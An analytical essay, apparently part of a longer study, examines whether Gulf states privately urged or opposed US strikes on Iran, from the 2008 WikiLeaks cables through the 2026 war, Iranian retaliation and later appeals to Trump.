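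*Attacking the Atom*, a later paper by Kreps and Fuhrmann, asks whether bombing nuclear facilities affects the spread of weapons. That bears on how much a strike is worth to anyone, but not on who asks for it. The paper's notes cite a 2010 newspaper report that Saudi Arabia had urged the United States to attack Iran. Testing the third view properly would mean recording what each exposed ally said, in private and in public, about every strike its protector considered. For Taiwan, that became possible only decades later, when the American government released its records, and two lines of Chiang's request are still missing.

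## Whether public opposition is sincere: the Gulf states before the 2026 war with Iran

In April 2008 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia appeared to want an American attack on a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme, as Chiang Kai-shek had in the 1960s. Abdullah met General David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, and Ryan Crocker, the American ambassador there. Two days later Adel al-Jubeir, the Saudi ambassador in Washington, reminded an American diplomat in Riyadh that the king had often urged the United States to attack Iran. "He told you to cut off the head of the snake," al-Jubeir said, according to a secret American embassy cable that WikiLeaks published in 2010.

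Saudi Arabia is a frontline state because much of its oil industry lies along the Persian Gulf, opposite Iran and within range of missiles that cannot reach the United States. It did not publicly ask for war. In Ahram Online's *WikiLeaks*, Anwar Eshki, a Saudi writer close to the royal court, dismissed the leak and insisted that the king had always opposed any war in the region.

The full text, now online as the U.S. Embassy in Riyadh's *Cablegate* (2008), makes it less certain that the king wanted an attack than the famous phrase suggests. It deals mostly with Iraq, where the king and his princes wanted to resist Iranian influence. The foreign minister asked for harsher sanctions on Iran, including a travel ban and limits on bank lending, and added only that nobody should rule out military pressure. The call for an attack comes second-hand, from al-Jubeir, but Petraeus and Crocker both cleared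 the cable, so they presumably did not think he had misrepresented the king.

Porter and Lobe (2010), two journalists who reviewed the leaked cables, doubt that even an exact quotation would reveal Saudi policy. Chas Freeman, a former American ambassador to Riyadh, told them that such talk would fit a Saudi habit of "ingratiating themselves with their protector". Vice President Dick Cheney had visited the kingdom less than a month before Petraeus did, reportedly to seek support for military action, so the king may have been telling the Americans what he thought they wanted to hear.

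Other Gulf leaders also changed their emphasis between conversations. In 2007 Mohammed bin Zayed, now president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), told the Americans that Iran's programme "must be stopped by all means available". The diplomat who reported this advised Washington to bear in mind how much the UAE wanted advanced weapons. Two years later Mohammed bin Zayed told another American visitor that bombing would only delay the programme and that war would only harm his country. A Kuwaiti official said many Kuwaitis had once hoped for a "silent, targeted strike" that would leave the region calmer, but by 2010 they feared what would follow. Bahrain's king was firmer, telling Petraeus in 2009 that letting the programme continue was more dangerous than stopping it, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. cables "wiki-leaked" show Gulf hawkish on Iran*.

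All of these men spoke in confidence, but that does not prove they were sincere. A ruler who depends on American protection has a reason to sound firm to an American general, just as he has a reason to sound peaceful to Tehran.

### The turn to caution, 2019–2025

On 14 September 2019, drones and missiles hit the Abqaiq oil-processing plant and the Khurais oil field in eastern Saudi Arabia, briefly cutting the kingdom's oil output by about half. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed Yemeni movement, claimed the attack. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. President Trump, then in his first term, did not retaliate. Radio Yei's *Saudi Arabia lost faith in Washington during Iran war* traces Saudi doubts about him to that decision.

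The attack showed Riyadh that a few fairly cheap weapons could do great damage to the kingdom's main source of income, and that its protector might not respond. A government that may have to face retaliation alone has less reason to encourage a war.

In March 2023 Saudi Arabia and Iran agreed, with China's help, to restore the diplomatic relations that the Saudis had broken off in 2016. *Four Arab states urged against US-Iran escalation, official says* (El Dahan and Mills, 2026) links the agreement to the Saudi government's wish to concentrate on the economy. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs the government, was spending heavily on tourism, sport and new cities, all of which depend on foreigners feeling safe. The agreement also gave him a direct line to Iran's leaders, which he could use to promise that Saudi Arabia would stay out of a war.

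After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Trump ordered final planning for an American strike around the time that a hoped-for meeting with Iranian officials fell through, according to Axios' *It was a headfake* (2025). On 22 June American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Although the stealth bombers flew from Missouri, Iran responded the next day by firing missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. Iran gave warning beforehand, air defences stopped nearly all the missiles, and nobody was hurt. On 24 June the Saudi crown prince assured Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, that Saudi airspace would stay closed to any operation against Iran, according to Shafaq News' *Saudi Crown Prince vows no airspace access for attacks on Iran* (2025).

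The Gulf states learned that Iran might fire at an American base even when the bombers had come from somewhere else. For Trump, however, Iran's mild response strengthened the impression that another war would be over quickly, according to *How Trump Took the U.S. to War With Iran* (Swan and Haberman, 2026).

### The lobbying of January 2026

Protests over the economy broke out in Iran on 28 December 2025, and the authorities responded with lethal force. On 2 January Trump threatened to intervene if the government killed peaceful protesters. By mid-January, estimates of the death toll ranged from about 2,600 to 3,428, according to Middle East Eye's *Gulf leaders convinced Trump to go easy on Iran, say officials* (2026). On 13 January Trump told the protesters that help was on its way, and the next day some personnel left Al Udeid in case Iran retaliated.

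Gulf governments spent those days trying to stop Trump from striking Iran. A senior Saudi official told AFP that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman had led a "long, frantic" effort to persuade him to give Iran a chance, and had warned him of "grave blowbacks" in the region (L'Orient Today, *Saudi, Qatar, Oman convinced Trump to 'give Iran a chance'*, 2026). El Dahan and Mills add Egypt to the group and report that the four governments also told Iran that attacking American facilities in the Gulf would harm its relations with countries in the region. They wanted that warning to make Iran less likely to hit the Gulf if Trump did strike.

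An Arab diplomat and a Gulf official said in Ynet's *Advisers were certain Trump would approve an Iran strike* that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt regarded Iran as a threat but worried more about regional instability. Another diplomat told Alhurra that American intelligence expected Iran to target American installations in the Gulf, including Al Udeid, and that governments whose plans relied on foreign investment found this risk intolerable.

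Trump was threatening to punish Iran for killing protesters, not to stop a weapons programme. The lobbying is therefore good evidence that these governments feared retaliation, but weak evidence about what they would do if a strike were likely to remove a weapon they also feared.

By the afternoon of 14 January Trump had decided to wait. A senior American official quoted in The Nightly's *In Iran crisis, Trump confronted limits of US military power* (2026) said the key moment came when Trump heard, through his envoy Steve Witkoff, that Iran had cancelled the planned executions of 800 people. He also had other reasons to hold off. Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues note in *All the President's men* that the United States had no aircraft carrier in the region and that its bases there were short of air defences. Israel Hayom's *How Trump stopped the strike on Iran at the last minute* (2026) reports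 that senior aides warned of escalation and that the treasury secretary preferred to continue economic pressure.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a personal warning from the Saudi crown prince was one reason for the delay. The Saudi claim has much better support than Kim Young-sam's, because officials from several governments confirmed the lobbying within weeks rather than years. It is harder to tell how much the lobbying influenced Trump, since he might well have waited anyway.

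Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also telephoned Trump on 14 January to ask for a delay. He had been pressing for an attack for months and wanted time to finish preparing Israel's missile defences. Israel was therefore making the same request as the Arab governments that week, although it hoped to join Trump in a larger attack later. Saudi Arabia might likewise have wanted only a delay, or it might have opposed any attack.

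Saudi Arabia refused the use of its airspace nearly two weeks after Trump held off, so the refusal cannot have caused his decision. On 27 January the crown prince told Pezeshkian by telephone that Saudi Arabia would not allow its airspace or territory to be used for military action against Iran. Al Riyadh Daily's *HRH the Crown Prince Speaks with Iranian President* adds that the refusal covered attacks "from any party, regardless of their origin". The National's *Saudi Arabia will not allow airspace to be used for attack* (2026) notes that the UAE had made a similar pledge days earlier. By then Trump had ordered a large military build-up, which came to include two carriers. With carriers and long-range bombers, American forces could start a war without Saudi runways, so the pledge might reassure Iran without doing much to stop Trump.

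### What the Saudis reportedly said in private

On 30 January, three days after that call, Khalid bin Salman, the Saudi defence minister and the crown prince's brother, met about 15 Middle East experts and representatives of five Jewish organisations in Washington. Four people in the room described the meeting to Axios. The minister thought Trump would have to act after weeks of threats but should also try to limit the risk of a regional war. "At this point, if this doesn't happen, it will only embolden the regime," he told them. He had met the secretaries of state and defence at the White House the previous day, and two of the four understood that he was repeating what he had said there.

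A *Washington Post* report of 1 March, the day after the war began, cited four anonymous people "familiar with the matter", whose governments it did not identify. They said the Saudi crown prince had telephoned Trump several times over the previous month to urge an attack, while publicly supporting diplomacy. He reportedly warned American officials that Iran would emerge stronger and more dangerous if the United States did not strike now, after assembling its largest force in the region since 2003. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the report as *Push from Saudis, Israel helped move Trump to attack Iran*.

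The Saudi embassy's spokesman, Fahad Nazer, called the report false. In Arab News' *Saudi spokesperson refutes Washington Post report on lobbying Trump* (2026), he insists that the kingdom had consistently supported a diplomatic agreement and had never lobbied "the President to adopt a different policy". If Trump already meant to attack, urging him to go ahead was not asking for a different policy, so the denial does not rule out what the *Post* described. Taken literally, it also contradicts the senior Saudi official who had told AFP in January about the frantic effort to change Trump's mind.

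Later accounts conflict. Mazzetti and colleagues, writing on 2 March, emphasise Netanyahu's pressure and mention none from Riyadh. Swan and Haberman, who reconstructed the February meetings in detail, also mention no pressure from Riyadh. These omissions are only weak evidence against the *Post*'s account, because few people witness a telephone call between two leaders. In May, Axios' *The year that shook the Gulf* (2026) called the crown prince "initially pro-war" and reported that the UAE's president had lobbied Trump against the war, but named no source for either claim.

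Wong (2026), in *How the Iran War Ignited a Clash*, also reports that the crown prince pressed Trump to cripple Iran. But in Radio Yei's retelling, which closely follows Wong's article, the crown prince described the risks of war before it began and urged Trump on only once the fighting had started. The sources were people whom American officials had briefed, and Saudi Arabia denied this version too. The *Post* and Wong therefore seem to disagree about whether the crown prince asked for the war or only wanted the United States to finish it.

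Both sides had a motive to mislead. Critics were accusing Trump of fighting Israel's war, so American officials could gain by saying that an Arab ally had wanted it too. Saudi officials were under Iranian fire and had a strong reason to deny this. The defence minister's remarks are the strongest evidence, since about 20 people heard them and four described them. They make it likely that at least one very senior Saudi had stopped arguing privately against a strike by the end of January. It is much less certain that the crown prince asked for one.

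### Three readings of the Saudi position

Riyadh may simply have changed its mind. In mid-January the United States could offer only a hurried strike, with little defence against Iranian retaliation. A month later it had a force that could fight for several weeks. As in the earlier example with invented units, a neighbour with much at stake could reasonably reject the weaker strike and favour the stronger one. Doing nothing had also become riskier, because Iran might take an American retreat after such a build-up as proof that it could defy Washington. The defence minister's phrase "at this point" fits this explanation. But a change of mind does not explain why Riyadh kept opposing the attack in public.

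Another possible explanation is that the crown prince wanted the strike, or had come to accept it, and objected publicly in the hope that Iran would spare his oil plants. People familiar with his thinking told the *Post* roughly this, and it fits the pledge he made directly to Iran's president, which his state news agency then published. It fits early January less well. American officials told Axios that the Saudis were practically begging them not to bomb at that time, and a government that secretly wanted the attack would have had little reason to do that.

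A third possibility is that the Saudis told each audience what it wanted to hear. They promised Iran that they would stay out, and encouraged Trump once he seemed set on war. Axios suggests that they may have concluded that Trump had already decided, and that they did not want him to see them as opponents. This is the fear of abandonment that Snyder described, and it resembles Freeman's explanation of the 2008 cable. The defence minister's listeners on 30 January also worried that the kingdom was drifting away from Israel, which gave him another reason to sound tough on Iran.

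If this third reading is right, private statements are no better a guide than public ones. One partial test is whether a government told its listener something unwelcome. In early January the Saudis risked their standing with Trump by arguing against an intervention he had publicly threatened, so their fear was probably real. Encouraging him once he was already leaning towards war carried no such risk. Several of Trump's advisers told Swan and Haberman that he had effectively made up his mind weeks before the attack, so any Saudi encouragement in February is weaker evidence of what Riyadh wanted and of how much it influenced his decision.

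A mixture of the three seems most likely. The Saudis feared a strike in early January, decided to back Trump once war looked probable, and kept up the public refusal for protection. Better records could show whether that is right.

| Evidence | Change of mind | Insurance | A message for each audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated notes of the calls with Trump | Against a strike, then for it as the American force grew | For a strike throughout | For or against, depending on what Trump seemed to favour |
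| Internal Saudi discussions | A reversal, with reasons | A steady wish for a strike | More concern about losing Trump than about the strike itself |
| Talks with other Gulf rulers | The same shift at the same time | Quiet approval of a strike | A different position for each ruler |
| Permission for American military flights | Refused at first, then granted | Granted in secret from the start | Granted when Washington pressed for it |

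Flight records may be the easiest of these to obtain, and they would show whether the kingdom did what it said. *How the Saudis wriggled out of the Iran conflict*, a Spectator opinion piece written after the war had begun, calls the claim that nobody was using Saudi airspace for offensive operations a "fiction". If so, the kingdom broke its promise to Pezeshkian during the war, though it would still be unclear whether the crown prince had meant it in January.

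The UAE is just as exposed to retaliation as Saudi Arabia, and both governments had made much the same public promise about their airspace. If the UAE's president did lobby against the war while the Saudi crown prince favoured it, exposure alone cannot predict what a frontline state will want.

### The decision to strike

By February the dispute had shifted from the protesters to Iran's nuclear programme and missiles. Trump's envoys demanded that Iran give up uranium enrichment altogether, and Iran refused. The February dispute was closer than January's to one over a weapons programme, although the warnings attributed to the Saudis were about a stronger Iranian government and did not mention enrichment.

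On 11 February Netanyahu presented his case in the White House. Swan and Haberman report that his team saw only a minimal chance that Iran would attack American interests in neighbouring countries. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was more worried, and warned that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf. Neither Swan and Haberman nor Mazzetti and colleagues describe anyone in these meetings passing on an objection from a Gulf government.

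The United States and Israel did postpone the attack by a week, but for operational and intelligence reasons, according to Axios' *U.S. and Israel delayed original Iran strike by a week, officials say* (2026). Then, on 23 February, Netanyahu told Trump that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his top advisers would gather in one place that Saturday. Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026) reports that this call settled the timing.

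The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio told congressional leaders that Israel was determined to attack, and that Iran would then fire at American bases whoever had struck first. A Gulf ruler who believed this would expect war anyway and have little to bargain with. Objecting would annoy Washington without preventing the missile attacks. Trump later denied that Israel had led him into the war and said he might have forced Israel's hand.

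Trump's envoys reported from Geneva on 26 February that the talks were making no progress. At a final meeting that evening, Vice President JD Vance called the war a bad idea but promised to support it, and nobody else tried to stop it. Trump gave the order at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February. Eleven hours later, bombs fell on Tehran and killed Khamenei, and Iran retaliated across the Gulf, including against Saudi Arabia.

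## What changes after retaliation: the Gulf states from March 2026

On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, Iran fired at least 247 ballistic missiles and 230 drones at the UAE, Bahrain and Qatar, according to Long War Journal's *Iran expands retaliation for US-Israel campaign across Arab states*. It aimed more than half of the missiles and about nine in ten of the drones at the UAE, which had promised a month earlier not to let anyone use its airspace to attack Iran. Saudi Arabia had made the same promise, and Iran fired at it too. Their public objections seem to have done very little to protect the two countries.

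The attacks also changed what Gulf governments asked of Washington. By late March, several that had warned against the war wanted it to continue, but by May some of the same governments were asking Trump not to attack.

### What Iran hit

Jalal (2026), in *DATA*, counted at least 7,911 missiles and drones that Iran and its allies launched between 28 February and 7 April. They launched about 2,767 of these at the UAE, roughly twice as many as at Israel, which had started the war together with the United States. Official Arab statistics, as reported by 961today, give at least 6,413 for the Arab states by 9 April, which is close to Jalal's total without Israel.

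Iran directed most of its fire at military or unidentified targets. ACLED, a group that tracks armed conflict, counts 172 attacks on non-military sites in the six Gulf monarchies by 30 July in *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026). These were about 18 percent of all Iranian attacks on their land. Nearly half of the 172 hit oil, gas, power or water plants, and about a quarter hit airports and ports. The rest hit factories, office towers, data centres and government buildings. The table combines these counts with Jalal's and, for Oman, the figure in Arab News' *GCC received 83% of Iran's missiles and drones*.

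| Country | Missiles and drones, to 7 April | Non-military sites attacked, 28 Feb–8 Apr | 9 Apr–17 Jun | 18 Jun–31 Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 2,767 | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| Kuwait | 1,168 | 32 | 1 | 10 |
| Saudi Arabia | 931 | 26 | 0 | 1 |
| Bahrain | 665 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| Qatar | 316 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Oman | 22 (to late March) | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Few people died, considering how much Iran fired. By 9 April the attacks had killed 13 people in the UAE, about one for every 200 missiles and drones, and by 11 June they had killed three in Bahrain. Air defences explain much of this. Reuters (2026) published Emirati figures on 3 March showing that only one of 186 ballistic missiles had landed on the country's territory, compared with 57 of 812 drones. A refinery is harder to protect than these figures suggest, because a single drone can start a fire. More than 70 percent of the attacks in ACLED's count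 damaged their target or set it alight.

Iran also restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas. *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears* (Al Lawati and Anderson, 2026) reports that Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait still faced major disruption to their trade in late September. *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the region, cites a Pentagon estimate of at least $5 billion in damage to American bases. The naval base in Bahrain was in such poor condition that American ships went to Diego Garcia, an island more than 2,000 miles away.

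Gulf governments had predicted much of this. They had urged Trump to choose diplomacy and warned him about energy markets, according to a *Financial Times* report reprinted in The News International as *Iran's surprise counterstrike* (2026). Iranian commanders had said openly that they would hit American bases and were ready to close the strait. Yet Defence Security Asia reported that senior American officials admitted the scale and accuracy of the retaliation exceeded their intelligence estimates. Trump later said that nobody had expected Iran to fire at the Gulf states.

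This helps to explain why the danger to the Gulf did not restrain Trump as the danger to Seoul had restrained earlier presidents. Washington had long taken North Korea's artillery seriously, but Iran's mild response in June 2025 had made its threats look empty.

### Four governments that wanted more war

In the first weeks, Gulf officials complained that Washington had ignored their warnings and given them too little notice of the attack. By the end of March, four of the six governments wanted the bombing to continue. *Gulf allies privately make case to keep fighting* (Madhani, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials from Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain privately told the Americans they did not want the operation to end without significant changes in Iran's leadership or a dramatic shift in its behaviour. A Gulf diplomat said the UAE was pushing hard for a ground invasion,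 which Kuwait and Bahrain also favoured. Oman and Qatar, which often mediate between Iran and the West, preferred a diplomatic solution.

Saudi Arabia argued that ending the war at that point would not produce a good deal. It wanted a settlement that dealt with Iran's nuclear programme, destroyed its ballistic missiles, ended its support for armed groups abroad and prevented it from closing the strait again. The last three demands concerned weapons and methods that Iran was already using against its neighbours.

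The evidence comes from anonymous American, Gulf and Israeli officials, and the Americans and Israelis had reason to exaggerate Arab support. Semafor's *Gulf leaders push for Iran escalation privately and peace publically* points out that Gulf leaders were still calling for de-escalation in public. But the Emirati position was partly public. Noura Al Kaabi, a minister of state, wrote in a newspaper column that a government which fired missiles at homes was "no longer an acceptable feature of the regional landscape".

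A government that opposed starting a war can later oppose stopping it without changing its values. Before 28 February, refineries and airports were still intact, and war put them at risk. By late March Iran had done much of the damage, and a ceasefire would not undo it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that another month of bombing would have a 0.2 chance of causing the neighbour 40 more units of harm, but would reduce by 0.3 the chance that Iran recovers and later causes it 100 units of harm. The bombing would then add 8 units of expected harm and prevent 30, so the neighbour wants it to continue.

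That result depends on the bombing doing lasting harm to Iran and on the air defences holding. If the bombing lowers the chance of a recovery by only 0.05, and the chance of further damage rises to 0.5 because interceptors are running out, the neighbour expects to gain 5 units and lose 20. It should then ask for a ceasefire. The Gulf states' position moved roughly this way between March and May, though no document shows that their leaders reasoned like this.

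They also doubted that the United States would finish what it had begun. Yasmine Farouk of the International Crisis Group told Madhani and colleagues that this doubt made some Gulf states reluctant to join the fighting. She thought that an attack killing many people in one of them could overcome that reluctance.

Trump agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April, about a week after these reports. Iran still had missiles and now claimed a right to control the strait, so the four governments had not got what they asked for. Their advice to continue seems to have influenced him as little as their earlier advice not to begin.

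### Splits after the ceasefire

The Gulf states agreed that the strait should reopen but not on how. *Gulf unity frays as Iran war tests Hormuz strategy* (Ben Ari, 2026) links the disagreement partly to trade, since only some of the states can export oil without using the strait. The UAE also angered Saudi Arabia in April by leaving OPEC, the oil exporters' group.

In May Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the UAE's president, complained publicly about neighbours that acted as both victims and mediators. He called this "grey position" more dangerous than doing nothing. But the UAE was also restoring flights and trade with Iran. ACLED records no Iranian attack on non-military sites in the UAE after 17 June, when the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war.

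The memorandum soon failed. Euronews' *Gulf states brace again for fiery US-Iran showdown as tensions spiral* (2026) reports that on 8 July Gulf governments again urged both sides to keep negotiating. Within days the United States began 13 consecutive nights of bombing in Iran. It first hit military sites on the coast, but The Washington Post's *Trump's infrastructure strikes leave Iran's economy battered* reports that it soon also hit bridges and tunnels around the port of Bandar Abbas. Iran responded by firing at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan.

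Some Gulf states had by then begun to consider fighting back. In The Jerusalem Post's *Bahraini analyst to 'Post': Increased chance of 'limited' Gulf strikes on Iran*, Ahmed Alkhuzaie, a Bahraini analyst, said on 13 July that "limited strikes" on Iran could not be ruled out if the attacks continued. ACLED states that Kuwait and Bahrain had already attacked Iran early that month. If so, Bahrain had already done, perhaps secretly, what Alkhuzaie described as a possibility.

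At the end of July, Saudi Arabia joined the United States in a strike on pro-Iranian militias in Iraq. Axios reported on 1 August that the Saudi defence minister, Khalid bin Salman, had told Vice President Vance that same week that the kingdom favoured de-escalation with Iran. These positions are compatible because Iran could do Saudi Arabia far more harm than the militias could, especially if the Americans first destroyed Iran's oil industry. An attack on the Abqaiq oil plant on 27 July, nearly seven years after the first one, had just shown the Saudis how exposed they still were.

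### The appeals to Trump

On three occasions in 2026 Trump said that he had put off an attack on Iran because Gulf leaders had asked him to.

| Date | Who appealed | What was planned | What Trump did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Leaders of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE | A "very major attack" the next day; targets not announced | Postponed it, at first for two or three days, and told the military to stay ready |
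| 2 August | The same three countries; Trump also mentioned Iranian officials | "The biggest attack since World War II", that day; energy sites under consideration | Dropped the plan to give talks more time |
| 9 November | Qatar's prime minister in person; Trump also named Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Kuwait | New strikes with no announced date; nuclear sites the likely targets | Held off for the time being but kept a naval blockade |

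In May the three leaders told Trump that negotiations were close to success. They were also worried about retaliation, according to *Gulf states talk Trump out of Iran strikes* (Haleem, Kamiar and Barabas, 2026). Trump said he hoped the delay to the strike would last "maybe forever" (*Trump Says Iran Strike Called Off After Gulf Allies Appealed*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

The August plan followed an Iranian missile strike on an American base in Jordan. Trump said he had asked the Saudi crown prince what he wanted the United States to do, and that the prince preferred a deal, "because you don't know where these attacks lead". Only a day earlier, Trump had warned that American forces would hit Iran very hard (Madhani and Magdy, 2026, *Trump says Gulf leaders' input weighed heavily in decision to hold off*).

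In November the Qatari prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, made his case at the White House. Trump said he was acting "at the behest of countries that are their neighbors" (Holland, Ehab and Cornwell, 2026, *Trump says Qatar, Saudi prefer peace in Iran conflict*).

Only the last of the three plans is known to have been aimed mainly at nuclear sites, and this comes from two European officials, not from Washington. The Straits Times' *Trump's Iran threat renews Gulf fears of a war it didn't choose* (2026) reports that, according to the officials, the likely targets included research facilities and Pickaxe Mountain, a site linked to the nuclear programme. They expected an attack to weaken Iran's capabilities without destroying them. Frontline states have most reason to oppose this kind of strike.

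In August the Americans were considering strikes on energy targets to punish Iran and reopen the strait. In May an Iranian member of parliament guessed that the Americans might hit Isfahan, where Iran has done nuclear work, or Kharg Island, from which it exports most of its oil. The first two appeals are therefore better evidence of how allies try to limit a war they are already in than of how they respond to a preventive strike.

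In June, Gulf and South Asian leaders also rushed to present Trump with a deal before he could attack Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gulf leaders reportedly raced to stop Trump's attack on Iran, presented deal*. That night Trump told supporters that the war was over. He met Gulf leaders in New York on 22 September, while he was considering whether to "annihilate" Iran's government.

The smaller attacks continued despite the November pause. American forces had reportedly struck Qeshm, an Iranian island in the strait, the night before Trump announced the pause. After further American strikes on the island, Gulf countries said on 18 November that they had intercepted missiles and drones from Iran and its Houthi allies (Alashray, 2026, *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*). The Gulf countries attacked included Bahrain and Kuwait, according to Al-Monitor's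 *Gulf nations attacked after US strikes Iranian island* (2026).

### Iran's threats to its neighbours

In early August, Iran told the Gulf states that it would hit their oil, power and water plants unless they persuaded Trump to stop, according to Reuters' *Iran warns Gulf states* (2026). The threat to water may have been the most frightening, because much of the region's drinking water comes from plants that desalinate seawater.

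This is Schelling's hostage argument in practice. The Gulf states were the hostages, and they could call Trump. They would argue against an attack for their own reasons, and he might listen to them when he would not listen to Iran.

Iran's earlier threats against its neighbours had depended on their helping an attack. In May an Iranian official said Iran could hit oil facilities in countries from which attacks were launched. On 1 August its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told his Saudi counterpart that Iran would respond to hostile action by the United States or Israel, and to any regional country that took part or cooperated. A neighbour could stay safe from threats of this kind by keeping American bombers off its runways. Under the broader threat later in August, a Gulf state could refuse all help to the Americans and still lose its power stations if Trump attacked.

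The broader threat gives a government more reason to lobby, but it also removes part of the reward for staying neutral. If Iran is going to hit a country whatever that country does, its government may as well let the Americans use its bases, or join them in destroying the missiles. This may be why Iran did not treat all its neighbours alike. After the June memorandum, it left non-military sites alone in Qatar and Oman, which were mediating, and in the UAE, which was rebuilding relations, but attacked such sites in Kuwait and Bahrain 17 times by the end of July. The reward still had limits, since Iran acknowledged in July that it had attacked Oman, where it claimed to be aiming at American military facilities.

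Iran also had reasons not to carry out its worst threats. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) judges that Iran's relations with the Gulf states limited what it could do to them while it tried to make the war more damaging for Washington. Once Iran destroyed a desalination plant, it could no longer use the threat of destroying it as leverage, and the plant's owner would have less to lose by entering the war.

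Tehran developed its plan to hold the Gulf's oil route hostage well before the war, according to regional sources familiar with Iranian planning cited in The News International's *Iran unleashes oil shock to blunt US firepower* (2026). By November, Tehran had drawn up new target lists that included undersea communications cables.

### Whether the appeals stopped the attacks

Trump had a motive to give Gulf leaders the credit. Saying that allies had asked him not to carry out the enormous attack he had threatened would make him look considerate rather than weak. In May Qatar's foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that Qatar had argued for de-escalation but declined to comment on Trump's version of the conversations.

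Trump also had other reasons to wait. The war had used up an estimated half to two-thirds of the American stock of certain interceptors, which could take at least five years to replace. Oil was expensive, the war was unpopular, and his party faced elections in November. Talks were under way before each pause, and Gulf governments were helping to run them. When they told Trump in May that a deal was near, they may have influenced him mainly by passing on news from the talks.

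The August appeal has the best evidence behind it. Axios described the crown prince's call before Trump announced his decision, so nobody invented it afterwards to explain the delay. Two American officials and a third source confirmed that the crown prince had raised concerns, and according to another account he urged Trump not to attack. The postponement also lasted without a deal, and seven weeks later Trump was still deciding whether to escalate. But on the day of the call, mediators had also made progress in talks about the strait, according to a source who knew about them, though Iran denied that it was discussing a reopening.

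In November the election was over, so Trump no longer risked losing votes in it by attacking. That makes the Qatari visit look more important. But voters angry about the war and energy prices had just punished his party, and the interceptor shortage had not eased. His promise was also more limited than it sounded, since the blockade and the exchanges of fire continued.

The list of pauses is misleading on its own because it leaves out the appeals Trump rejected, which he had little reason to mention. He started the war in February despite warnings from the Gulf. In July he bombed Iran for 13 nights after Gulf governments asked both sides to keep talking, and Bahrain and Kuwait were among the states that suffered as a result. A practical veto would have to work even when the protector badly wants to strike, and these two cases suggest the Gulf states did not have one.

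The Gulf rulers had the most influence when Trump was undecided and they asked him only to wait. He gave up little by postponing an attack, because the aircraft and ships stayed where they were. None of the accounts of the three appeals describes a Gulf ruler threatening to close a base or withdraw permission to fly. The rulers seem to have relied on persuasion and their usefulness as mediators.

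Still, persuasion may have prevented a great deal of damage. If the August attack on Iran's energy industry had gone ahead, Iran would probably have carried out at least some of its threats against the Gulf states' energy industries. A Gulf official was less impressed by this kind of influence, telling reporters in early November that "in the end, only one person decides".

### Whether the bases protect or endanger

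Ministers and officials argued about the American bases at the Manama Dialogue, a security conference in Bahrain that ended on 1 November. The Straits Times describes visible damage from Iranian strikes near the naval base, a few metres from people's homes. Emile Hokayem of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which organises the conference, summed up Iran's message to the Gulf states as "those bases didn't protect you, they exposed you". He said Iran's real aim was for American forces to leave the region.

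The political scientist Gregory Gause had already rejected that argument in *American Bases in the Gulf* (2026). He points out that Iran also struck hotels, civilian airports and pipelines. He thinks it attacked the Gulf states because their oil matters to the world economy and because they are tied to the United States in trade, finance and technology as well as defence. In his view, the bases had helped to deter attacks for more than thirty years and stopped doing so only when Washington gave up deterrence and tried to overthrow Iran's government.

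The pattern of attacks gives him some support. Qatar has the largest American base in the region but received about a ninth as many missiles and drones as the UAE, which Gause describes as having no formal American base but granting access to its facilities. After June, Iran spared Qatar's civilian sites but hit those of Kuwait and Bahrain, which also have American bases. A country's relations with Tehran therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the number of Americans it hosted. Kuwait and Bahrain may also have attacked Iran themselves, which would be another difference from Qatar.

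According to Gause, all the Gulf governments refused to let American forces launch attacks from their territory, though they allowed other uses such as refuelling. Madhani and colleagues, however, write that the United States did launch strikes from bases in the Gulf. If Gause is right, the refusals neither prevented the war nor persuaded Iran to spare the countries that made them. If Madhani and colleagues are right, at least some governments broke or abandoned their promises, and Iran had a better excuse for attacking them.

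A second analysis from AGSI concludes that having fewer American bases in the Gulf would remove one of Iran's stated reasons for attacking but would not end the danger. The Gulf states would still be rich, close to Iran and friendly with Washington, and they would have fewer American air defences.

Many Gulf officials fear such an American departure. Washington has discussed reducing its forces in the region in the longer term, and in September Trump showed little willingness to defend Saudi Arabia directly when the Houthis and Iraqi militias attacked its energy plants. Middle East Eye's *Asset or liability* reports that the Americans had "stonewalled" Gulf states that were running short of interceptors. According to ACLED, American forces had reportedly let through some missiles and drones that did not threaten American troops. That might be a sensible way to save interceptors, but a government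 whose refinery was at risk would take it as confirmation that the United States would not protect it.

Gulf rulers therefore asked Trump for both restraint and firmer promises of protection. The war had made them more afraid of entrapment, because it drew Iranian fire, and more afraid of abandonment, because it used up the weapons that might have stopped that fire. Hasan Alhasan, a Bahrain-based analyst quoted in Ya Libnan's *Trump to meet Gulf Arab leaders as regional wars widen* (2026), said that the Gulf states preferred diplomacy, but that Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and the UAE did not want it "at any cost". A deal that ended the bombing but left Iran in control of the strait might be worse for them than for the United States.

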